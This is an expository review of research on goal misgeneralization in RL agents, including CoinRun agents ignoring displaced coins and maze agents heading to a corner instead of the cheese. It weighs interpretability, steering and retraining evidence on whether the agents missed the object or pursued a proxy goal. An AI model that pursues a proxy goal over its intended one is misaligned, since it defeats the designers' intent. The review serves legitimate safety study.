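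T.N. must have registered the barriers in some sense, since he walked around them, but he had no awareness of them that he could report. His case is therefore evidence that information can be good enough to guide walking yet unavailable for other purposes, which is different from failing to detect an object at all.

It would be a mistake to generalize much from one walk down a corridor, because T.N. still uses a stick and needs a guide in daily life. An earlier patient had avoided an obstacle in the blind part of his visual field while reaching, but Ross, Schenk and colleagues conclude in *Avoiding unseen obstacles* that pathways outside the cortex can't by themselves sustain normal obstacle avoidance in reaching. D.F., whose primary visual cortex is largely intact, does better on tasks of this kind. *Intact automatic avoidance of obstacles in patients with visual form agnosia* (2006) found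 that she adjusted her reach around obstacles, as healthy people do.

The patients are an imperfect guide to trained networks. Researchers can ask D.F. what shape a block is and compare her answer with her grip, but a CoinRun agent outputs only actions and an estimate of future reward. A probe might find information about a coin inside the network, but that would not show that the agent uses it. The patients also lost abilities they once had, whereas a network may never have learned to recognize the object. Brains have partly separate pathways for recognition and action, while the actor and critic in the edited CoinRun network share most of their layers. The patients' cases make the missed-object explanation easier to take seriously, but they don't show how likely it is for any particular agent.

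### What training requires an agent to detect

The pressure that training puts on a network is a better guide to what it is likely to miss. Detecting an object improves an agent's choices only if the best action sometimes depends on that object, given everything else the agent can detect.

If the best action in every training situation can be worked out from the rest of the scene without knowing an object's position, a policy that ignores that position can earn as much reward as one that uses it. In CoinRun, saws appear in varying places that can't be reliably predicted from the rest of the image. An agent that ignores them dies more often, so training favours policies that detect them. The coin always lies at the end wall in training, so an agent that runs there earns no extra reward for detecting it.

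The invisible-saw control gives a rough measure of the incentive to detect saws. When saws were made invisible, the trained agent completed almost 32 fewer levels in every hundred. This may overstate the incentive, since an agent trained with invisible saws from the start might have found safer ways to move.

The blind navigators offer some direct support for this argument. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorized the shortest paths instead of learning to follow walls. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. They also found no convincing evidence that a map could be decoded from agents with depth cameras, and suspect that these agents had easier solutions. The gridworld tree also fits the argument, since it learned to identify its goal only after the researchers began moving the goal during training.

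Training an agent to detect an object need not teach it to recognize that object in any rich sense. The team that edited the CoinRun network suspect that an agent can solve the game with visual shortcuts, such as detecting small arrangements of pixels. A shortcut for saws would let the agent survive on images like those in training, but it might fail on a saw drawn in a different style.

A network can learn to detect objects that its actions don't depend on. Detecting coins helps the critic predict reward, because a visible coin means that reward is near, and CoinRun networks do develop some response to coins. The argument therefore leaves open whether an agent detects coins, but it gives a strong reason to expect that the agent detects saws.

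### Varied training and readable features

The same team proposed the "diversity hypothesis", which says that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, its training is varied enough at that level. A feature is a pattern of internal activity, and it is interpretable if people can tell what it responds to. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects from one game level to the next, and the interpretable features the team found in the network's third layer respond to objects.

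To test the idea, they trained agents on different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's features consistently picked out the same objects and affected the critic in a way that made sense. The table shows their average results.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
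| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99 percent of their own training levels. Those trained on few levels had learned strategies that did not generalize to new levels, and their networks were much harder to interpret. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the critic's value estimate rose smoothly, as if the network had memorized how long each level took, and the features behind that estimate responded to irrelevant background objects.

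The team called the hypothesis "highly unproven". The two researchers' judgements were subjective and sometimes differed widely. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and the team stopped collecting judgements once the trend looked clear. The team also acknowledged a more basic weakness in one half of the hypothesis. Variety alone can't guarantee that a network will develop a feature, because the feature must also be relevant to the task.

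They tried to add variety by retraining the agent with randomly generated artwork and by adding noise to the images, hoping that one of their methods for visualizing features would work better. Neither change made a noticeable difference. They suggested that an agent could still succeed by using simple shortcuts, and that variety may have to be judged against what the task requires.

This qualification makes the hypothesis hard to apply to the coin. The levels varied, but the agent could collect the coin without using that variety to tell coins from other things. There is no agreed measure of how much variety is enough, so the hypothesis can't predict whether a network trained this way would recognize a coin somewhere else.

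## Did the CoinRun agent see the coin it ran past?

At least five groups have trained their own CoinRun agents, using different networks and training algorithms, and all of these agents ran past displaced coins. The groups have measured how often the agents collect the coin, what their critics predict, what their networks contain and how different training changes them. Most of these measurements were meant to show whether the agents were trying to get the coin, which is a separate question from whether they saw it.

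### Taking the coin out of view

Shah and colleagues ran the displaced-coin test on their own agents, which also typically ignored the coin and ran to the end. In the researchers' published videos, the level then continues until time runs out, and the agent receives no reward.

They repeated the test with an invisible coin, and the agents earned almost exactly the same reward. These rewards are averages over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each. Shah and colleagues infer that the agents picked up coins only by running into them on the way to the end. This inference is reasonable because an agent that steered towards coins should earn more when it can see them.

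The result doesn't show whether the agents saw the coin, because making displaced coins invisible changes nothing whether an agent fails to detect them or detects and ignores them. Average reward is also a coarse measure, since an agent that approached some coins and avoided others could earn the same total as one that ignored them all.

Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and got a slightly different result. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that treats it as invisible. If the agent were completely blind or completely indifferent to the coin, there would be no gap, so a real gap would be evidence against both of these extreme explanations. The agent may have responded to some coins. Random placement sometimes puts the coin close to the end wall, where it looks much as it did in training, and those levels alone could explain the gap. Counting the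 misses by distance from the wall would show whether they do.

The two agents differed in several ways.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | None; acts on the current image | Recurrent, with 256 units |
| Training algorithm | PPO | V-MPO |
| Training levels | 100,000 | Almost 100 million |
| Effect of being able to see the coin | Somewhat fewer misses | Almost none |

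An agent without memory can react to a coin only while the coin is on the screen. A recurrent agent can combine several glimpses and could in principle turn back for a coin it has passed. A momentary failure to detect the coin is therefore a less convincing explanation for the recurrent agents that Shah and colleagues trained. The remaining explanations are that these agents consistently failed to detect the coin or that they detected it and were consistently indifferent to it. Surprisingly, only the agent without memory showed some response to coins, but the other differences between the agents are too large to attribute this to memory.

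Armstrong and colleagues' trained agent collected 59.13 percent of displaced coins on 50,000 levels, while their random script collected 55.50 percent. If the script ran on as many levels, that gap is more than ten times what chance would usually produce. But the script is also worse at avoiding monsters and pits, so the gap doesn't isolate any effect of seeing the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's skill at avoiding hazards plausibly explains the whole gap. Their percentages can't be compared with those of Langosco and colleagues, because the two groups used different baselines.

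They also show the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin is in plain view behind it, which they take as clear evidence that the agent is pursuing the end of the level. The behavior is striking because the agent has nothing else left to do. Yet in ordinary training the coin never appears to the agent's left, since the agent approaches from the left and the level ends when it touches the coin. A coin behind it is therefore unfamiliar, and even an agent that recognized the coin might never have learned to go back.

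### What the critic predicts

In the network Langosco and colleagues used, the actor and critic share convolutional layers but have separate layers after that. Information about a coin might therefore affect the critic's estimate even if it never changes what the agent does.

Langosco and colleagues found that, in a sample of 950, a visible coin made no significant difference to the critic's value estimates. The estimates were highest for the end wall.

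A simple calculation shows why this result is hard to interpret. In training, the coin and the end wall come into view together. Suppose that the critic's estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when they do. If the critic adds w_coin for the coin and w_wall for the wall, training requires only that

w_coin + w_wall = 2

The critic could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add 0 for the coin and 2 for the wall. All three critics make identical predictions on every training level. Training therefore never fixed w_coin, the number of points the critic adds for the coin, and this is the only weight the experimenters measure when they move the coin.

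A critic that detects coins well may still give them no weight, because the wall supplied the same information during training. Its value estimate would then stay the same when the coin is moved, just as it would if the critic could not detect coins at all. A clear rise in the estimate would have shown that the network registered the coin, but the lack of a rise doesn't show that it failed to.

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, and there are hints of a small one. jbkjr and Langosco followed the critic's estimate through one test level and thought it plausible but uncertain that the estimate reacted to the coin. The estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall. Langosco and colleagues also mapped how strongly each pixel influenced the critic. The end wall had a large influence, and the coin, enemies and saws occasionally did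 too. They concluded that the coin might influence the critic somewhat.

If a coin's pixels change the critic's output, the network is using some information from the coin, but it may be responding to a patch of yellow without identifying the object. The maps are also hard to interpret. Saws sometimes seemed to raise the estimated value, so Langosco and colleagues looked only at the size of each influence, not its direction.

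In another experiment, the researchers made the end wall permeable to test whether the actor was heading for it. The agent ran straight through in all 114 trials. An agent that stopped at the wall just 3 percent of the time would have had about a 3 percent chance of running through every time. The actor was evidently heading right, whatever value the critic assigned to the wall.

This is the clearest case in CoinRun of an agent registering something without pursuing it, although the object was a wall, not the coin. The wall must have registered somewhere in the network, because the critic's estimates depended on it, yet the actor ran on. The network could also register the coin while the actor runs past it. The experiment also weakens any argument from the critic to the actor. The two outputs can respond to different things, so a critic that gives no weight to the coin is weak evidence about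 what the actor can detect.

### A coin feature that depended on its surroundings

The interpretability team that made a CoinRun agent partly blind to saws also found a feature in its network that responded to coins. In the ordinary game, visible coins usually raised the critic's estimate of success.

In at least one case, the feature responded to a curved, yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as if it were a coin. The critic's estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single time step.

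This suggests that the network may respond to something yellowish beside a wall. Judging by the network's filter sizes, each position in the layer where the team found the feature draws on a patch of about 24 by 24 pixels in an image 64 pixels wide, which is large enough to hold a coin and a good piece of the wall beside it. But this was one mistake, and the colour alone might have caused it. The team did not report moving the shape away from the wall to see whether the false detection disappeared.

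jbkjr and Langosco ran this same network on levels with displaced coins. It behaved like their own agent, ignoring the coin unless it happened to run into it. At first sight this is strong evidence for the wrong-goal explanation, because here was a network with a known coin detector that ran past coins. However, the detector had proved itself only on coins at the end of the level.

jbkjr and Langosco looked for signs that the network still detected the coin when it was elsewhere. The critic generally no longer assigned the coin a positive value. They also repeated their search for features, using images from levels with displaced coins. In the ordinary game, the search had found one feature that clearly seemed to detect coins. This time, several features responded to images with coins, but some also responded to saws and others to coloured ground. None seemed to detect coins independently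 of their surroundings. jbkjr and Langosco called the results "somewhat inconclusive" and thought the network was sensitive to the coin in some way they could not identify.

Taken at face value, this favours the missed-object explanation, because a detector that works only in familiar surroundings would often fail on a coin in the middle of a level. But Jacob Hilton, who had helped them with the tools, raised several problems in a comment on the post.

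One was that they had mixed two versions of the game. The network had trained on the original version, which shows the agent's speed as a pair of shaded squares in the top left corner of the image. The levels with displaced coins came from the later version, which lacks these squares.

The coin feature also responded strongly to one of those squares when the character was moving right at full speed, so removing the squares could change the feature's activity even if the coin hadn't moved. Part of the apparent failure to detect displaced coins may therefore come from the change of version. Hilton pointed out that trained networks were available for both versions, so anyone could repeat the analysis with a matching pair.

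Another problem is that the search keeps only the features with the largest effects on the critic. It could have missed the original coin feature if that feature still responded to displaced coins but affected the critic less. Hilton suggested finding the feature in the ordinary game first and then measuring it on the new levels.

The example images used to label a feature can also mislead, because they show only its strongest responses. One feature in the published network looks like a saw detector from its examples, but it often responds to platforms without saws. Similarly, coins may have only a small effect on a feature whose examples are full of them, so even the coin feature in the ordinary game may be less specific to coins than it looked.

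### Early layers or later ones

Hilton also distinguished two places where the network's response to a displaced coin could break down. The early layers might respond to the coin less strongly, or the later layers might make less use of the response. A feature's contribution to the critic's estimate is roughly its activity multiplied by the critic's sensitivity to it:

contribution ≈ activity × sensitivity

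Suppose a coin at the end of the level produces an activity of 10 and the critic's sensitivity is 0.2, so the coin adds 2 points to the estimate. For a displaced coin, this contribution could fall to 0.2 because the activity drops to 1 or because the sensitivity drops to 0.02, with the other unchanged. The analysis by jbkjr and Langosco measured only the contribution, so it could not distinguish these cases. Hilton guessed that both changes were happening.

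If the activity falls, the network barely registers the displaced coin, as the missed-object explanation predicts. If the activity stays high, the early layers do register the coin, but something later in the network does not use that information. That fits the wrong-goal explanation better but does not establish it, because the network could detect a small yellow disc without identifying it as the thing that brought reward. That identification may happen in the later layers, and a network that fails at it has still missed the object in one relevant sense.

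The network's structure makes both kinds of breakdown plausible. Convolutional layers apply the same filters at every position in the image, so a detector that relied only on the coin's pixels should work almost anywhere on the screen. If early detection fails, the detector probably relied on what usually surrounds a coin. The fully connected layers that follow have separate weights for different screen positions. Coins never appeared in the left half of the screen during training, so these layers had no training in how to respond to a coin there.

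Even a good answer to Hilton's question would only be about the critic. To find out how the coin affects the actor, researchers would have to make the same measurement on the actor's output.

### Asking for help at the end wall

Later experiments examined a layer close to the choice of action. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied whether a CoinRun agent could avoid skipping coins by asking for help. They trained one agent with coins at the end of the level and a second, the expert, with coins in random places. On levels with displaced coins, the first agent could hand control to the expert for one step at a time.

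In the simplest versions, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level, and asked most often when it reached the wall at the far right. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may then realize there is no coin to be found. If so, it must have some expectation about coins, which would be evidence against the idea that it can't see them.

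A simpler explanation is that the agent had little practice at choosing actions beside the wall, because in training the level ended when it touched the coin there. It could be unsure what to do in that position whether or not it registers coins.

Trinh and colleagues then applied an anomaly detector, a program that flags unfamiliar data, to the activity in the agent's second-to-last layer. They hoped it would react to misplaced coins, but they found no correlation between the requests for help it triggered and the appearance of a coin.

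Their most informative experiment used two helpers trained directly on the levels with displaced coins. At each step, each helper decided whether the original agent or the expert would act. One helper received the raw image, while the other received only the activity of the agent's penultimate layer. The table shows how often each helper chose the expert.

| What the helper received | Coin present | Coin absent |
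|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's penultimate layer | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first helper learned to call the expert when a coin appeared. The second tended to call the expert near ledges, where coins often lay in its training levels. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation does not capture the coin's existence, and that its training algorithm ignores things not immediately relevant to reward.

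This is the best available evidence that little information about displaced coins reaches the last stages of the network. It makes it less likely that the agent represents the coin right up to the moment of choice and then prefers the wall, which is one version of the wrong-goal explanation.

Their abstract's claim that the agent doesn't represent the coin "at all" goes further than the experiment supports. The second helper asked for help about twice as often when the coin was absent, so its behaviour was not independent of the coin. Ledges might explain that difference, but so might a faint coin signal. The helper also learned by trial and error and had found a strategy that worked well without coins, so training put little pressure on it to find such a signal. A probe trained to detect whether a coin is on the screen would be a more direct test.

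The experiment also covers only the penultimate layer. A policy that always heads right doesn't need information about coins to choose an action, so that information may be gone by the penultimate layer even if the early layers detected the coin perfectly. It would also be missing if the early layers had never extracted it. The result supports the view that the network lost the coin by the penultimate layer, but doesn't show where.

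### Moving the coin during training

Moving the coin occasionally during training prevents much of this failure. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues, describes a series of agents trained with the coin in a random place 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of the time, then tested with it always in a random place. The more often the coin had moved in training, the less often the agent ran past it to the end of the level. The commenter adamShimi noted that 2 percent was enough to cut the failure to about a third of its original frequency.

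The agents also died or got stuck more often as the coin moved more. adamShimi guessed that a few displaced coins might teach an agent that heading right is not enough, but not give it the skill to do better.

The incentive in these experiments was very small. An agent that always ran to the end would lose reward only on the 2 percent of levels with displaced coins, and it would collect some of those coins by accident. If it collected 59 percent of them, as the agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained did, its total loss would be

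0.02 × (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.008

or less than 1 percent of the available reward. Training that came within 1 percent of the best possible score could have settled for that policy, and mostly it did not. For a network of this kind, learning to find and pursue coins must be fairly easy once there is any reason to do so.

Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions. In one experiment, they placed the coin only at the 80, 90 or 100 percent mark of the level. The resulting agents collected coins anywhere in the level, including the first four-fifths, where they had never encountered one in training. This is what one would expect if a detector had come to rely on the coin itself, and it suggests that the coin's constant pairing with the end wall may have been a bigger obstacle than distance along the level.

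Both groups trained new agents from the beginning with more varied coins, so those agents could have learned to recognize coins and to pursue them at the same time. Their success shows that this kind of network can readily learn both, but it isn't direct evidence that the original agents, whose coin never moved during training, already recognized coins and only needed a different goal.

Armstrong and colleagues came closer to a real repair. After ordinary training, their modified agent explored 50 levels with displaced coins without receiving any reward. A proprietary algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then identify the correct one by choosing between two pictures. The agent trained on the inferred coin reward for another 100,000 time steps, compared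 with 200 million in ordinary training. A more cautious version pursued the average of the two rewards without a human choice.

| Agent | Displaced coins collected |
|---|---|
| Random rightward script | 55.50% |
| Ordinary agent | 59.13% |
| Agent pursuing the average of the two rewards | 65.42% |
| Agent pursuing the inferred coin reward | 71.70% |

The agent trained on the coin reward also turned back from the end wall to collect a coin. In the same situation, the ordinary agent had kept jumping. In another level, the ordinary agent stayed on the left, apparently held back by monsters, while the retrained agent jumped straight to the coin.

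Such fast improvement is modest evidence that the network already had some usable information about coins. Levels can last up to 1,000 steps, so 100,000 steps could be as few as 100 levels. That is not much experience for learning a new coin detector, but it would be enough to connect an existing one to the agent's actions.

The existing detector may not have been a coin detector, though. Networks that can pick out saws, boxes and enemies have filters for colours and edges, and a coin is small, bright and always looks much the same. Brief training might have turned those filters into a coin detector for the first time. Repeating the retraining with an object the agent had never encountered would show how much its earlier exposure to coins had helped. It is also unclear why the retrained agent still failed to collect more than a quarter of the coins. It may have died on the way to some and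 overlooked others.

### The measurement still missing

None of these studies reports how strongly the original coin feature responds to a displaced coin when the network plays the version of the game it trained on. Hilton's 2021 suggestions amounted to measuring this.

A strong response to the coin would show that the early layers register it, and researchers would then examine the later layers. Those layers might identify the coin correctly while the actor still moves right, or they might never connect the coin with the reward that used to be beside the wall.

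A weak response would show that the agent at least partly missed the coin, but not that it would have changed course for a coin it recognized. The answer could also differ between agents. The one Langosco and colleagues trained seems to have responded slightly to visible coins, while those Shah and colleagues trained seem to have hardly responded.

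## Did the maze agents see the objects they passed by?

The CoinRun experiments leave open whether a network still registers its goal object after someone moves it. Researchers have come closer to an answer in a maze game, where the agent controls a mouse. Langosco and colleagues ran two experiments there. In one, a mouse trained to reach a piece of cheese later ran past it towards the corner where cheese used to be. In the other, a mouse trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line. Both are standard examples of goal misgeneralization, but later studies suggest opposite answers for the two. A cheese-trained network kept track of the cheese wherever it lay, whereas the red line was often missing from the image the other agent received.

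### Cheese and the top-right corner

Software generates a new maze for each level, from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left. The network controlling it has no memory and receives the whole maze as an image of 64 by 64 pixels. Reaching the cheese earns 10 points and ends the level.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents with cheese that could appear anywhere within a square region in that corner. The larger the region, the more often these agents found cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

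*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these networks, trained with cheese in a region of 5 by 5 squares. It focused on mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate, and excluded those with cheese in the training region, which left 5,239 mazes.

The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes, so this agent did not simply ignore displaced cheese. It sometimes went to the corner instead, and occasionally ended up in neither place.

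Mini and colleagues asked whether features of the maze could predict which it would be. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

P(reaches cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃))

Here x₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, x₂ is the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and x₃ is the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The constant b and the weights w come from fitting the formula to the data. All three weights were negative, so greater distances made the mouse less likely to get the cheese.

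The formula was right about 82.4 percent of held-out mazes. Always guessing "reaches cheese" would have been right about 71.4 percent of them, so using the three distances avoided nearly two-fifths of the errors. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts, rather than choosing between them at random.

The straight-line distance from the fork shouldn't matter to an agent that plans its path to the cheese. Walls block the direct route, so only the number of steps should count. If the mouse prefers cheese that is closer in a straight line when the number of steps is the same, something perceptual is affecting its choices. Perhaps the network detects nearby cheese more strongly, or it detects all cheese equally well but nearby cheese influences the mouse more.

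The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the others. Dropping the straight-line distance from the formula reduced its accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 percent. When Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks trained with other cheese regions, the weight on this distance was negative in nine of thirteen cases, zero in three and positive in one. The weights on the other two distances were negative in all thirteen.

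### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

To find out what the network detected, Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through it. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze's layout. When they moved the cheese around a maze, the high values in eleven of the channels moved with it.

A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the mouse does, so the researchers tested the eleven channels with a method called resampling. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the values of only those channels with values recorded on a second maze.

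If the channels encode only the cheese's location, replacing their values with those from another maze should often change the mouse's route when the cheese is somewhere else in that maze, but have no effect when it is in the same place. Across 200 mazes, using values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the fork in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent in the control, where the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

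The 11 percent shows that the channels also carry other information. The unchanged action in 60 percent of cases is less surprising, because the cheese's new position may be in the same branch of the maze as the old one, or the mouse may have been heading for the corner anyway.

Mini and colleagues got a weaker result when they averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes and compared the eleven channels with eleven others chosen at random.

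| Channels overwritten | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's position mattered for the tracking channels and hardly at all for the random ones, but Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is smaller than their hypothesis would suggest. One likely reason is that an average over whole mazes includes many squares where the cheese's position barely affects the mouse's next step.

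### Steering the mouse with one number

The researchers could also redirect the mouse by changing a single value in one tracking channel's grid to +5.5, leaving the other 32,767 values in the layer unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

They measured how well this worked using the probability that the network assigned to each step of the direct path to a target. For a path of t steps with probabilities π₁ to π_t, the score is

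(π₁ × π₂ × … × π_t)^(1/t)

The score is a typical probability per step, not the chance of reaching the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with the cheese removed, it averaged 0.647 over all targets when Mini and colleagues edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

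These experiments are much stronger evidence of perception than any available for CoinRun. The network's internal activity tracks the cheese even in places where it never appeared in training, and changing that activity changes where the mouse goes. So when the mouse fails to reach the cheese, the usual reason can't be that the network didn't detect it.

Poor detection might still explain some failures, because a detector that works in general could miss the cheese in particular mazes. Comparing the channels' activity in mazes where the mouse took the cheese and mazes where it did not would show whether this happened, but Mini and colleagues do not report that comparison.

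Their edits provide indirect evidence instead. If the mouse passed distant cheese because the signal in these channels was too weak, strengthening the signal should have drawn the mouse to the cheese. But the mouse sometimes ignored the location they had marked with a large value, especially when it was far from the route to the top-right corner. In those cases, something after detection seems to have kept the mouse away.

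### Hiding the cheese or removing the goal

Mini and colleagues describe the eleven channels as part of the network's representation of a goal, but one could equally describe them as a record of where the cheese is. A person who wants cheese will walk to the kitchen or the cellar depending on where they believe it is, so changing the belief redirects them without changing what they want. Steering the mouse through these channels therefore doesn't show whether they represent a goal or a belief about where the cheese is.

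Another of their experiments has the same ambiguity. They recorded the layer's activity with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without. The difference between the two recordings is what they call the cheese vector. They then added a multiple α of this vector v to the layer's activity a at every later step:

a′ = a + αv

Subtracting the vector (α = −1) made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. The researchers first say this weakens the mouse's pursuit of cheese. In an appendix, they argue that the subtraction probably removes the network's ability to see cheese at a particular location, because the mouse often behaved exactly as it did when there was no cheese in the maze.

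There is good evidence that subtracting the cheese vector keeps the agent from perceiving the cheese, rather than from wanting it. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If subtracting the vector removed a general desire for cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was. In a few mazes, however, subtracting the vector had a different effect from hiding the cheese.

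Adding the vector with α = +1 did not make the mouse more likely to seek the cheese. This is what one would expect if the network already registered the cheese well enough that a stronger signal would make no difference, and it is further evidence that weak detection was not what kept the mouse from the cheese.

### From seeing the cheese to choosing a direction

If the network has located the cheese by its middle layers, a later part of the network must send the mouse to the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a forum post about the same network, looks for the cause in the last convolutional layer, shortly before the network chooses an action. High activity in several channels there pushes the mouse in a particular direction, such as up for channel 121 and right for channel 73.

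When channel 73 was highly active at a fork, the mouse went right 98 percent of the time, whether the cheese was inside or outside the training region. With cheese inside the region, the path to it also led right 98 percent of the time. With cheese outside, that path led right only 33 percent of the time, and in most of the mazes where it didn't, right was the way to the corner. Some of this difference probably arises because forks in the training-like mazes are closer to the cheese, which the analysis did not control for.

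The post then describes trying to help the mouse by switching off channel 121. In 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the original network reached the cheese in 40 percent and the edited one in 52 percent. The edit gave the network no new information about the cheese, so the network may have already located it, with the push upwards overriding that information.

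But the mouse starts at the bottom left, level with the cheese. Any edit that reduced upward movement would keep it nearer the bottom, where it might find the cheese by chance. Running the edited network with invisible cheese would show how much of the improvement came from luck. The experiment does show that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, and that this push often makes the cheese harder to reach.

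The evidence suggests that this network detects the cheese and has learned to pursue it, but that its attraction to the top-right corner is often stronger. This is close to the wrong-goal explanation, except that the agent has the intended goal as well as the proxy. Other cheese-trained agents may not be like this one.

### What the fixed-corner agent had to learn

Training favored looking for cheese in this particular network, because the cheese could be anywhere in a 5 by 5 region. A mouse that simply ran to the corner square would have come close but missed the cheese on many training levels, so it had to find the cheese once it was nearby.

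The better-known agent did not need to detect the cheese during training, because the cheese was always in the corner. The CoinRun agent's training was similar, with the coin always beside the end wall. Mini and colleagues briefly examined networks trained with the cheese on a single corner square or within a 2 by 2 region. Neither pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 region.

An agent that never learned to detect cheese would behave that way, but so would one that detects cheese and is drawn only to the corner. The eleven channels belong to a different network, so they don't show which explanation is right. Researchers have examined perception least in this kind of agent, even though it provides the most striking demonstration of a mouse ignoring cheese.

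### The line that disappeared

In the other maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it had to find the line each time rather than go to a fixed location. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem.

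In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tried to reproduce the result and found a problem with the natural conclusion that the agent had learned to pursue yellow things rather than lines. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the network. In a grid of 25 by 25 squares, each square ends up two or three pixels wide, so a thin diagonal line can fall between the pixels that are kept.

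In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the image erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20 percent of the time. Any object that remained was one to four coloured pixels. People watching the full-sized video would have clearly seen the mouse run past a red line, even when the network's image contained no line.

The table gives a rough calculation of how much this matters. It compares an agent that has no preference with one that always chooses the gem when both objects are visible. The calculation assumes that shrinking erases the two objects independently, that the mouse goes to the visible object when it can see only one, and that it reaches each equally often when it can see neither.

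| Visible to the agent | Share of levels | Chooses gem, no preference | Chooses gem, full preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Gem only | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Line only | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| All levels | 100% | 65% | 85% |

An agent with no preference would still choose the gem 65 percent of the time. The observed 89 percent is well above that and close to what a full preference would produce. On these assumptions, the disappearing line does not fully explain the result, but it greatly reduces the evidence, because only about 41 of the 102 trials would have offered the agent a choice between objects it could see.

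The shrinking also affected training. If the yellow line was invisible on half the levels, the agent had to reach its goal on many of them without seeing it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned a rule such as "follow the left wall" for those levels. The mazes have no loops, so following a wall eventually leads to every part of the maze. The agent could therefore have navigated successfully without seeing its target, as the blind agents did in virtual houses.

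The cheese agents received images of the same size. Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted only lines and gems, so shrinking the images may occasionally have erased the cheese as well.

### A maze where both objects stay visible

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a version of the test without these flaws. Every maze was 5 by 5 squares and filled the image, which made both shapes easy to see. They redrew the lines and gems in matching pure colours, because the original yellow line and gem were slightly different shades and the red line contained a few yellow pixels. They also removed dead ends, so the mouse could always reach one object without crossing the other.

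Training an agent now took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, and the researchers trained more than 1,000. The number of steps an agent took to reach a goal gave them a simple measure of its skill. A trained agent took 4 steps on average, while an agent that moved at random took 96.

They also measured how often an agent hits an object by accident. In a maze with a yellow line and an invisible object, the agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20 percent of the time on its way to the line. Choosing an object 80 percent of the time therefore counts as a full preference for it.

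The first agent they trained behaved like the original one, preferring the yellow gem to the red line. They then trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and its training levels. Most of the agents strongly preferred the gem, but several navigated just as well and had no preference.

When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem, while others still chose the gem. This is hard to explain if the agents had learned either "go to yellow things" or "go to lines".

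### Seeing in one colour channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation that depends on how the network receives colour. It receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. There is no yellow grid, because yellow is red and green together.

| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (in training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
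| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

An agent can find the yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both. All three work equally well in training, so the reward doesn't determine which one a network learns to use.

In a maze with a plain black background, an agent that relies on the green grid can't see a red line, because the line has a value of zero in that grid, the same as the background. The agent detects only the yellow gem, so it runs to the gem. If the line is green, both objects appear in the green grid, and the agent may choose the line because its shape is familiar. An agent that relies on the red grid would not detect the green line and would go to the gem.

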